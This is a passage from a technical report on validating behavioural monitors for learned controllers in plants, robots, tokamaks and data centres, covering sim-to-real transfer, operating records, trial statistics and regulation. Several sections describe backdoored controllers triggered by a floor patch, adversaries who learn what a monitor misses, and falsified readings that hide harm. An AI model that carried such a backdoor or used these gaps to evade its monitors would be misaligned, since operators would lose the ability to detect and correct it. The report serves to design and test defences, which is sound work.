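Under the standards in FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), US planners must compare their grid models with actual behaviour at least every 24 months. The order calls this "validation" and distinguishes it from "verification", in which engineers check a model against the equipment's design and settings documents. If a firmware update changed a plant's settings just after validation, the model could stay wrong for nearly two years. A model used by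 a plant monitor therefore needs both checks, repeated after every update.

### Controllers trained in simulation and run on fusion machines

A tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and its controllers must act within a fraction of a second. Researchers have trained several controllers in simulation and then run them on real tokamaks. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that a controller kept the plasma's height stable over several runs. The researchers built their simulator from records of real runs, and tested the effects of imperfect measurements and actuator limits before running the controller on the tokamak.

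They also added an integral term, which accumulates any remaining error and adjusts the command until the error disappears. This helps the controller, but a monitor that measures only the plasma's position could miss a mismatch between model and machine, because the position would look normal while the commands carried a permanent correction. A monitor that also recorded the commands could detect a change in that correction.

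The transfer was less complete in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), where the controller had to make the plasma rotate at target speeds. On the machine, it followed the targets with a steady error, but in a simulation of the same experiment it tracked them well. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to sensing and timing. The simulator used smooth rotation estimates calculated offline, while the machine used a different, real-time estimate, and the simulator left out actuator delays.

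*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) is more relevant to unfamiliar operating conditions. The researchers varied the plasma and the hardware during training, for example by changing the initial coil currents by up to 100 amperes in either direction. They say the range of this variation defines where the controller will work reliably, and that the controller becomes less precise outside it. A monitor could record these limits and warn operators when the machine goes outside them.

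Despite these successes, a monitor may not transfer as well as a controller. A controller can tolerate a moderately wrong model because it uses feedback to keep correcting its commands. A monitor that scores prediction errors has no such correction, so every error in the model affects its scores.

### Moving a failure detector onto a robot

Most tests of monitors in both settings come from robotics. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on simulated runs of a humanoid robot. The monitor learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and estimates how much each one usually varies, so the same error counts for more on a steady sensor than on a noisy one. In simulation, with thresholds that flagged 0.5% of normal runs, it detected 67% to 75% of abnormal runs, depending on the task.

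Munn and colleagues then reset the thresholds using three one-minute normal runs on the real robot. The table shows the results of 78 further runs. They also added to RAPT a check on the range of each reading, which accounted for two of its 56 detections.

| Monitor | Abnormal runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| LSTM-VAE (neural network) | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
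| Deep SVDD (neural network) | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 |
| Isolation forest | 16 of 63 | 2 of 15 |

RAPT was also the best of these monitors in simulation, so the simulator correctly predicted which one would do best. It is much less clear whether the false alarm rate carried over, because one false alarm in 15 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. To confirm a rate below 0.5%, Munn and colleagues would have needed about 600 normal runs without a false alarm. The higher detection rate on the robot does not mean the monitor worked better there, because the thresholds and the mix of faults were different.

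Other detectors' performance fell more between simulation and real hardware. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that follow written instructions, with a detector that reads the network's activations. For one type of controller, an existing detector had an F1 of 0.71 in simulation and 0.41 on a real robot. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73 on the real robot, because more than half of the runs failed. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised its F1 on the robot to 0.54, still worse than always predicting failure. With a second type of controller, the improved detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure. The tasks also differed between the simulator and the robot, so the simulator's errors may not explain the whole drop in F1.

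Studies disagree about how useful simulated training data are. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports that a detector trained only on simulated data struggled to recognise real failures. It worked best when the researchers trained its final stage on real failures alone, although earlier training in simulation still helped. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs outperformed one trained and calibrated on real runs. The better detectors in both studies used some real data, so neither study supports installing a monitor built using only simulated data.

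*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on robots. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector classifies correctly. The two results cover different tasks, so they suggest that the method suits both settings, but not that a detector fitted in one would work in the other.

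### Failures that the simulator missed

The most direct comparison between simulator and real hardware tested disturbances but did not include a monitor. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), a neural network steered a small rover around a track using a camera. The researchers altered the camera images in 60 ways, chosen so that about half had caused failures in simulation, and recorded whether the rover left the track. They ran each alteration twice in the simulator and once on the real rover, which gave 120 comparisons.

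| | Failed on the real rover | Safe on the real rover |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in the simulator | 58 | 3 |
| Safe in the simulator | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated rover left the track, the real one did too in 95% of comparisons. But when the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one still left it 47% of the time. The simulator was therefore useful for finding failures to investigate but unreliable for showing that an alteration was safe. The 120 comparisons reuse 60 real runs, so they provide less evidence than 120 separate trials would.

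If a plant simulator has the same weakness, engineers who use it to list the dangerous faults will leave some out. They might then fit a monitor to the listed faults and report a high detection rate, even though they never tested it on the faults that the simulator wrongly showed to be harmless.

### Attacks that do not transfer

Attacks can also work less well on real equipment. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes tests on a small wheeled robot that steered by a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker activated the backdoor by placing a printed patch on the floor. The patch changed the camera image, but the attacker could not control the laser readings, which varied with the robot's position, so the same patch gave the controller a different combination of inputs each time.

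The researchers trained three earlier attacks in a simulator and then tried them on the robot, where the attacks succeeded in 21%, 35% and 57% of trials. The researchers' own attack succeeded in 84%. They had trained its backdoor to respond to a range of patches, so it depended less on an exact combination of inputs. Without the patch, the robot still reached its goal in 89% of trials, compared with 91% when it used a controller with no backdoor.

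A monitor may therefore do well against a simulated attack that would have failed on the plant anyway, and then face a real attack designed for the few sensors an intruder can reach. For the invented tank, a realistic test might let the attacker design a backdoor that works while the flow readings stay genuine.

### From one simulated grid to another

Malik's grid controllers handled a larger simulated grid without retraining ("zero-shot" transfer). The same software simulated both grids, so this result did not test the controllers against errors in the physics or differences in sensing. Malik's action check also used that software, so its forecasts relied on the same equations as the simulated grid. On a real grid, errors in the check's model would sometimes cause it to approve a harmful command or block a safe one.

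A similar limit applies to the backdoor search by Chen and colleagues. They say their method for correcting a controller's actions can tolerate moderate errors in the simulator because it only compares short forecasts with each other. That is plausible over a few steps, but they did not test it on real equipment.

### Narrowing the gap

Engineers can start with a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which they connect the real control computer and the monitor to a simulated plant that runs in real time. This exposes problems with sensing and timing, such as late messages, rounded readings and a monitor that takes too long to calculate its score. Testers can also simulate dangerous faults without risk. But the water, heat or voltage still comes from the simulator's equations, so the test cannot reveal conditions nobody programmed or errors in those equations.

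Replaying plant logs tests a monitor against the plant's real physics. Engineers can run the monitor on several years of records in a few hours and count its alarms through winters, repairs and sensor replacements. The logs must be detailed enough, because hourly averages would hide a delay of a few minutes. They also record the plant under whichever controller was running at the time, so a low false alarm rate under the old controller may not hold under a new one. Since a replay cannot change what happened, it cannot show whether a handover to the fallback controller would have worked.

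In shadow mode, a program runs on live data without acting. If the learned controller is in shadow mode, engineers can compare its proposed commands with those of the controller in charge, but they cannot see how the plant would have responded to the proposals. Operators can introduce the controller in stages, as ENEOS did with its own. In the next stage, the learned controller can act while the monitor stays in shadow mode. This measures the monitor's false alarms with the learned controller in charge, but not whether operators or the fallback controller would respond well to a real alarm. Engineers would also need about three years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the monitor raises no more than one a year.

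Live data may contain few faults or none, so engineers have to create small, reversible faults on the real equipment, a method called safe fault injection. Munn and colleagues pushed their robot, changed its load and disabled motors. At the cooling plant, engineers could add 2 °C to a temperature reading sent to the monitor while the controller receives the correct one. This is safe, but it leaves out the controller's reaction. Partly closing a valve while operators stand by would include it. Even if the monitor detected ten out of ten such faults, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% (with 95% confidence). Engineers also cannot safely stage the most severe faults, and an injected fault does not adapt to the monitor as an adversary would.

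Finally, engineers can recalibrate the monitor on normal data from the plant. This corrects the false alarm rate but, as the cooling example showed, does not restore the detection rate. It can also hide an existing fault. When Munn and colleagues moved RAPT to the real robot, it flagged wrist motors whose control settings were too weak. If they had calibrated on those readings, the monitor would not have flagged the bad settings. It is safer to run the monitor with the simulator's thresholds first, investigate any alarms that persist, and only then reset the thresholds.

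The new thresholds apply only to conditions like those in the calibration data. RAPT ran 50 times a second, so its three minutes of data contained about 9,000 checks. A plant monitor that checks every five minutes would need a month to collect as many, and that month would cover only one season. The robust form of conformal prediction can allow for later changes in conditions only if the engineers can say in advance how large those changes will be.

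## Operating records from plants run by learned controllers

A few operators have taken a learned controller through these stages and left it running the plant for months or years. Their records are good evidence that such controllers can cope with weather, maintenance and worn equipment, but much weaker evidence about behavioural monitors. This is because most of these plants relied on people, fixed limits and interlocks for oversight, and the operators published little about what those safeguards caught.

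### A distillation column in Japan

The longest of these records comes from an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, where a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, and the plant saves steam by using as much waste heat as it can. Conventional controllers had not managed to do both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

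Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company automated the job. The article dates from 2026, and the controller's vendor, Yokogawa, supported its production. The project had four stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it.
2. They compared its actions with plant data and their own knowledge. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
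3. For six months the controller only made suggestions, and operators entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set both valves itself. It ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification.

Over the following year, the controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the raw material. It used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has been in routine use for more than four years, and Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, reports no problems related to the model.

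Sakura said that the AI was "never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted its commands, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the controller and return to ordinary control. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies had also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

None of these accounts mentions a behavioural monitor, so the operators judged whether the controller was behaving oddly. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, someone from the plant recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Since the product stayed within its specification, these calls look like false alarms. A monitor fitted to the operators' own valve records might well have raised the same alarms. Engineers could instead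 have fitted one to the six months of suggestions, but the plant had carried out only those that operators accepted.

The accounts leave out how many suggestions the operators rejected, how often the limits blocked a command, and whether anyone has stopped the controller since February 2022. They also contain no definition of a "model-related" problem. The company might not count a bad command as one if a limit corrected it before it did any harm.

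The four years also cover more than one version of the controller. Yokogawa introduced a more stable version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and plant staff were later working on another. The 35-day test therefore applies to a version that the plant soon replaced.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended data centre cooling settings, which operators applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which sent commands directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use, and the system chose the one predicted to use the least energy among those that met its safety constraints.

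Google listed eight safeguards:

| When it applies | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Before a command takes effect | The system discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently |
| | The cloud software and the site's own control system each check the command against constraints |
| During operation | Software watches continuously for broken constraints |
| | The cloud and the site stay in constant communication |
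| When something goes wrong | Control passes automatically to a neutral state |
| | The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes |
| | Conventional rules are ready to take over |
| | A person can override the AI at any time |

The continuous watch is the closest of these to a behavioural monitor, but as described it checks only for broken constraints. It could miss a controller that slowly used up a reserve while staying within every limit, as in the water tank example.

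Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, while training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Google had kept the system to a narrow range of operating conditions and planned to widen it later. A good safety record within that range would not have shown that the wider range was safe. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards blocked a command or took control from the AI.

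Later discussion has mostly been about the savings and what to call the method. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that people still cite Google's 2016 figure, a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy. It warns that such figures are not always comparable and may give operators little information about their own sites.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) called the method reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify it that way without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, say that the reinforcement learning algorithm they used in commercial buildings was similar to the data-centre one. The label matters little for monitoring, because networks fitted to plant data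 guided the commands in either case.

Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that a learned cooling controller trained in a simulator cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot, and that the company has extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. The article does not describe any safeguards, alarms or failures during operation.

### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues were more open about what went wrong. Their controller chose settings for the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, it alternated daily with a rule-based controller for three months. In hours with similar weather and cooling demand, the learned controller used 9% less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13% less at the other.

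The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the plant's readings. Every five minutes it considered up to 100,000 combinations of commands. Ten neural networks predicted the effect of each, and for an upper limit on a reading, the controller kept a combination only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45 °F and the networks' average prediction is 44 °F. If their standard deviation is 0.6 °F, adding it to the average gives 44.6 °F, and the combination of commands passes. If the networks disagree more and the standard deviation is 1.5 °F, the sum is 45.5 °F and the controller rejects the combination. This check makes the controller more cautious in conditions it has rarely encountered. But the same networks also choose the commands, so an error that all ten share would distort both the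 choice and the check.

Writing the constraints was difficult. The building managers had never needed to state them so exactly, and some combinations of constraints left the learned controller with no permitted action. At other times, the constraints barred it from sensible actions that the rule-based controller took. The researchers worked with the managers to relax these constraints.

Some sensor readings were also missing, stuck or physically impossible, and some sensors used different units from those in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the researchers noticed others only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

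Control returned automatically to the rule-based system if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action. People at either company could also switch the controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and someone then had to turn it back on by hand. A handover could result from bad behaviour, a software bug, conflicting constraints or an operator's unease. Luo and colleagues do not report how often each happened, although those counts would help in designing a monitor.

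Deciding what is abnormal can be hard. In one episode, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. A monitor that compared the chiller's setting with the limit would have raised a false alarm.

If someone then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F and break the limit. The developers retrained the controller every day, so it might take a day or more to adjust. A monitor that also read the pipe sensor could detect the problem straight away.

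### A disappointing result

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Darmstadt describe a learned controller that did worse than the rules it replaced in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. The controller managed a heating network in a research factory. Every three minutes, it decided which of two combined heat and power units and a boiler to run, and whether to store heat or release it.

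| | Rules, simulation | Learned, simulation | Rules, real plant | Learned, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature below target | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller was better on all three measures in simulation. On the real plant it cost slightly more to run, and the supply temperature fell three times as far below its target. The plant tests lasted only three days and started from different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

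A fallback restored the rule-based controller if the temperature in the middle of a storage tank left its permitted range (45 °C to 85 °C during production). The target at the top of the tank was 70 °C. A shortfall of 3.5 °C could easily leave the tank within its limits, so a record of fallback events alone might show nothing wrong. Comparing the shortfall with the rule-based controller's usual 1.1 °C would have shown a clear difference.

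The controller also kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, and it never used the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues think the causes included missing forecasts and a reward that did not encourage long-term savings. The controller behaved the same way in simulation, so a monitor fitted to its simulated runs would have classified this behaviour as normal.

Learned controllers can perform well after moving from simulation to a real building. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in which a learned controller ran a building's cooling for two months. It controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

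### Traffic, water and power grids

Records from outside heating, cooling and chemicals are fewer and shorter. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, used a small language model to control ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city. They had trained it first on human traffic experts' decisions and then by reinforcement learning in a simulator. More than 55,000 drivers pass through the junctions each day.

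In a six-week comparison with manual control, the average queue fell by 9% and the longest queue by 4%. The model picks from a fixed list of signal phases, each of which gives a green light only to movements that do not conflict. A bad choice could therefore lengthen queues but should not send cars into each other's path. The list would provide this protection even without a monitor. Zou and colleagues say that costs, safety rules and restricted access prevented longer trials, and that they could not analyse in detail how often the model became unstable.

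In water treatment, the company RLCore launched a learned controller in 2026 for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that operators can always take manual control. The estimate that a new customer could save 15% or 20% of its power bill came from a simulation, and the company was still waiting for plant data. Its chief executive, Ganesh Rao, gave the example of a football game that operators know will raise demand but that the controller has no information about. A monitor without that information could mistake the effects of the higher demand for a fault.

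For *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more than two years of readings from a filtration plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. Their program only predicts sensor readings and does not control anything, but the data still show how untidy plant records can be. The plant recorded 480 channels, and the researchers had 142 inputs left after removing channels with constant values or persistent gaps.

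Power grids are further behind in using learned controllers. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes AI voltage controls that researchers are testing in a laboratory.

A hotel cooling project by Ali and colleagues includes an automatic rule that resembles a behavioural monitor. The software can make the learned controller active after at least five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40%, and returns it to shadow mode if the measured rate reaches 60%. Whatever counts as a violation, the controller could therefore remain active with violations at more than half of its checks. It has so far run only in shadow mode, on 104 cooling units, so nobody has yet tested the rule with the controller active.

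### Endurance, disturbances and trust

Long operating records are best for revealing problems that take time to appear. The ENEOS controller's record covers several winters and maintenance shutdowns, which no 35-day test could include, as well as real changes in raw material. This is useful evidence that ordinary disturbances do not quickly cause a learned controller on that column to fail, although even a long run without problems sets only a loose limit on how often they will occur.

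ENEOS operators who once phoned to ask about stopping the AI now feel comfortable with it, according to Yokogawa's customer story. Across industry more widely, trust may be falling. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the data-centre industry in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. The paper proposes testing each learned policy in a simulated copy of the plant and having an expert approve it before use. Such checks may rebuild trust, but operators who trust a controller may also watch it less closely. Where people do the monitoring, as at the ENEOS column, that monitoring could weaken the longer the controller runs well.

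### Which safeguard did the work?

When several safeguards act together, a clean record does not show which of them mattered. Suppose a plant's controller makes one dangerous error a year. The action check misses 10% of such errors, the operators miss 20% of the rest, and the interlock fails to stop 1% of what remains. If the safeguards fail independently, the expected number of accidents is

1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year

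or one in 5,000 years. Adding a monitor that catches 90% of errors would make it one in 50,000 years. Ten years of operation would almost certainly be free of accidents with the monitor, without it, or with a monitor that never worked.

A log of what each safeguard did would be more informative. It could show, for example, that the monitor raised an alarm 20 minutes before the action check blocked a command, or that operators stopped the controller while the monitor showed nothing unusual. Ali and colleagues' software writes every abnormal event it recognises to one file, so that an empty file is evidence of a run without errors. But this can't rule out events the software doesn't recognise, which a behavioural monitor is supposed to find.

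Handovers can also make a controller's record look better than it should. If operators switch the controller off whenever conditions become difficult, its remaining hours will be mostly easy ones. ENEOS avoided this during its 35-day test because nobody took over from the controller. Lademann and colleagues avoided it by including the periods when the fallback was in control. An operator that publishes only results from hours under AI control should also state how many hours it left out and why.

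Selective publication adds a further bias. Suppose 20 plants try a learned controller and it works at ten of them. If eight of the successful plants publish their results and only one of the other ten does, readers will see a success rate of 89% when the true rate is 50%. The real proportions are unknown, but companies have a clear incentive to publish successes. Yokogawa sells the ENEOS controller, and Google and Meta described their own systems. The Darmstadt result came from a university with a research factory, which had less to lose by publishing it. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned cooling controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed, and that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the development of algorithms.

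None of these accounts describes a trial in which someone tried to deceive the controller or its safeguards. The ENEOS column may have run for four years without an intrusion, and its published record could not reveal a dormant backdoor.

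## What a monitor must be shown to do before a general claim is made

A test programme can create conditions that may never appear in an operating record like the one from ENEOS, such as an active backdoor or a falsified gauge. Its results support claims only about the conditions tested, so a general claim that a monitor works needs evidence for each kind of trouble operators expect it to catch.

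### Nine conditions to test

The table sets out a minimum test programme for one plant. It uses 30 trials because, if a monitor misses none of the 30, we can say that it misses fewer than about 10% of such cases.

| Condition | Failure it would expose | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons and load levels | The monitor flags ordinary cold weather or high demand, or misses faults in one season | An unbroken year of plant records with a fixed threshold, counting alarms separately for each season and load level |
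| Slow drift | The monitor accepts a gradual decline as normal | Faults added to plant records that grow over hours, weeks and months, some of them more slowly than the monitor updates itself |
| Sensor faults | A stuck or late reading hides a problem or sets off a stream of alarms | 30 trials of each type of fault, with the controller reacting to the faulty readings |
| Falsified readings | An intruder hides harm behind old or invented data | Trials with false readings on one sensor, on a group and on all of them, to find the smallest set that hides the harm |
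| Planted behaviour | A backdoor does damage through ordinary commands | 30 different backdoors built by people who did not develop the monitor, including some that act slowly |
| Adaptive adversary | Someone finds out what the monitor misses and does only that | An outside team with a stated threat model attacks the monitor, which its developers then leave unchanged. They report the worst harm done before an alarm |
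| Updated controller | The monitor's description of normal is out of date, or recalibration has made harmful behaviour part of it | The tests repeated after each update, with the old thresholds first and then the new ones |
| Several controllers at once | Each controller looks normal but their combined effect is harmful | Trials with all the controllers running, including small changes by several of them together |
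| Time operators need | The alarm is correct but comes too late | Unannounced drills on day and night shifts, timed from the start of the fault until the plant is safe |

Electricity Forum's *Enterprise AI Governance for Utilities* gives the example of a threshold that detects electric-car charging well in winter but may flag too much overnight consumption in summer, when air conditioning changes the pattern of demand. A year of records would reveal this, but a year contains only one winter, which may have been mild. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators already plan for bad conditions instead of typical days. Engineers could test a monitor the same way by replaying the coldest week and the period of highest demand in the plant's archive.

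Some controllers are updated too often to repeat a year of tests each time. The learned cooling controller in two commercial buildings, for example, was retrained every day. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) recommends controlled retraining, validated thresholds and drift detection for AI on the grid. Engineers could run a short set of simulated tests automatically before each update takes effect and run the full programme only for larger changes. They could also update the controller less often.

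When several controllers are in use, shared data can be as much of a problem as shared equipment. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI's risks to infrastructure, describes errors that spread through common data and dependent tools. If two controllers and their monitors all read the same faulty archive, it can cause errors in all four programs. The trials should therefore include a fault in whatever the programs share.

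An alarm is useful only if

detection delay + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the plant to recover < time until harm

In the tank example, the alarm sounded at 1:35, more than four hours before the reserve would run out. But the town needs a full reserve at six, and the tank gains 90 cubic metres an hour with the valve 95% open. An operator who opens the valve that far by 3:33 will have a full tank at six, so the deadline for opening it is just under two hours after the alarm.

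Two hours may not be enough, because the operator has to decide at night whether this is another false alarm. *SoK* warns that human control weakens under time pressure and when an AI system's recommendations are hard to understand. A drill that everyone expects, held on a quiet morning with the most experienced staff, would measure only the best case.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of faults. The chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

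(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty trials without a miss therefore support a claim that the miss rate is below 10%, and 300 support a claim that it is below 1%. The exact numbers are 29 and 299, and they rise quickly if the monitor misses anything.

| Misses | Trials needed for "below 10%" | Trials needed for "below 1%" |
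|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 29 trials, see one miss and then carry on to 46, a monitor that misses 10% of faults has a 7% chance of passing instead of 5% or less. The risk of passing a bad monitor is higher still if they try again with new versions. If they test five versions that each miss 10% of faults, using 30 trials for each, there is about a one in five chance that at least one passes.

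A test that allows no misses also fails many monitors that meet the 10% target. A monitor that misses 5% of faults would get through 30 trials without a miss only about 21% of the time. Allowing one or two misses requires more trials but rejects fewer of these monitors.

The bound applies to the mix of faults in the trials. Suppose a monitor is tested on 270 stuck valves and 30 backdoors and catches them all. The results support a miss rate below 1% for that mix, but only below 10% for backdoors. If a claim covers nine kinds of fault and the engineers want 95% confidence in all nine limits together, each kind needs about 50 trials without a miss, instead of 30, to support the same 10% limit.

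A similar rule applies to operating records. If events occur independently at a constant rate and none occurs in a period T, the rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence. With no events in 35 days, the rate could still be as high as 31 a year. With none in four years, it could still be as high as 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. The real rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to show that. Showing that an event happens less than once a century would take 300 years of operation without one, which could come from 75 similar plants running for four years each.

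These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If engineers repeat each of 30 faults ten times in a simulator, they have 300 trials, but the ten repeats may all give the same result. A rough correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every repeat gives the same result, they are worth only 30.

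The calculations also assume complete reporting. If a monitor misses one fault in 30 and the engineers leave that trial out as "invalid", they will report a limit of about 10% when it should be 15%. There can be good reasons to exclude a trial, such as a fault that never reached the equipment, but the engineers should write down the reasons in advance and apply them without looking at the monitor's output.

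The assumption of independence fails when an adversary chooses the attacks. Suppose there are 200 ways to drain a tank and the monitor misses one of them. If engineers choose methods at random, the monitor misses 0.5% of attacks and has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials. An adversary who finds the gap can use it every time, which raises the miss rate to 100%. More random trials would help only if they happened to reveal the gap.

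Counting the teams that searched for a gap makes more sense than counting the attacks they tried. If three independent teams fail, the chance that a fourth would succeed could still be as high as 63%. Few operators could pay for 30 teams, so a report should describe what each team knew, what it could alter and how long it searched. A limit on the harm itself is more useful because it can be established without sampling adversaries. The CUSUM test sets such a limit for the tank when the level gauge is correct.

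### What official documents ask for

CISA's guidance, the functional-safety standards and the EU AI Act are all relevant to behavioural monitors, but none explicitly requires a test in which an adversary tries to evade the monitor.

CISA published its voluntary principles in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then on the working plant. They advise limiting how far AI actively controls a plant without a person in the loop, and they say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

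The guidance on monitoring is close to what this kind of monitor does. It recommends that operators log each AI component's inputs and outputs, define safe behaviour, and compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real ones. As operators gain experience, they can move from fixed limits to anomaly detection. To prepare for failures, they should set thresholds for returning to conventional control and plan how to bypass or replace the AI.

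CISA and its partners also recommend "red teaming", in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Their example concerns software that predicts maintenance needs and does not include attacks on a monitor, though an operator could apply the advice to a monitor that uses machine learning. They also recommend continually refining AI models with new plant data. A monitor refined this way could come to treat a slow decline as normal, so each refinement needs approval and a new test.

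Functional-safety standards deal with equipment that must work when something else fails. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. IEC 61511 requires designers to consider whether one cause could disable several layers of protection. A monitor that shares the controller's computer and level gauge would be a poor independent layer, because one broken gauge could give both the monitor and the controller wrong readings.

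IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction that designers can assume from protection within the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, which is equivalent to missing one dangerous event in ten. About thirty successful trials would be enough to support that maximum. A safety function at the second of the standards' four integrity levels must fail on fewer than one demand in 100, which would take about 300 successful trials to show by testing alone. Both standards include instructions for designers to consider security threats, but neither sets out an adversarial test for a behavioural monitor.

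The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules for these systems do not apply yet. It treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as Mondaq's *AI Risk Poses Complex Challenges For Asset Management* explains. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment passed by the European Parliament (2026) on 16 June postponed them, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Council adopted it on 29 June. There are now two dates, which DLA Piper sets out:

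- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, including critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws cover, such as machinery

It can be hard to tell whether a system is a safety component. *Being Accountable is Smart* (2024) argues that the Act's definition lacks the technical detail that smart grids need, and proposes a further EU regulation with a method for supervising AI in the energy sector. The Act's original preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A learned monitor that looks for equipment faults might therefore count as high-risk, while the same program sold only to detect intruders would not. The controller might not count either if it is used only to save energy.

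Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring an adversarial test. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through tampered training data and inputs designed to cause errors. If a monitor is a high-risk system, its provider will need evidence that it can resist such attempts. But the article doesn't specify how much an adversary should know, how many attempts to allow or what result counts as a pass.

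American electricity companies have less regulatory guidance. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. NERC's mandatory security standards do require companies to manage changes to important grid systems, but companies may find this difficult if an AI model changes often.

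The electricity industry is also developing its own methods. In August, EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the power sector, announced SAFERai.power, a project with more than 25 founding members. The project is meant to produce a list of failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for the evidence that vendors and operators should provide, and an open-source assessment tool. The templates would be a good place to require adversarial tests of monitors, although they would not by themselves be legally binding.

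### Is this too much to ask of a working plant?

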